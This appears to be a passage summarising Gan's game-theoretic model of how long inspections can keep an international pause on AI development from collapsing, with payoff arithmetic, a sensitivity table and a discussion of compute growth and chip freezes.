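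To work out when inspections can deter cheating, Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A country caught in time scores 1. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating scores 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, so inspectors need at least a 32% chance of catching it to bring that down to 2.5. The less time they have, the more inspection this takes. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with racing, and won't pay more than that for inspections. At the price Gan assumes, this buys enough inspection only while inspectors have at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat. After 18.9 months of the pause, they have less time than that.

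| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader takes a month to restart | 14.8 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never holds |

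Gan chose the scores and the price of inspections for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. With the much higher risks from the racing scenario, the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that a country would rather keep waiting even if it caught its rival cheating, and the rival would know this.

The finding that the window shrinks is better supported than any of the dates. It bears directly on capital expenditure because, in Gan's model, the window shrinks only as compute grows during the pause. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would stay open. Most limits on capability leave companies free to keep building, which gradually weakens an agreement between rival countries. A freeze on chips would have its own weaknesses, because inspectors would have to find hidden chips and better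 training methods would still shorten the time a cheat needs.
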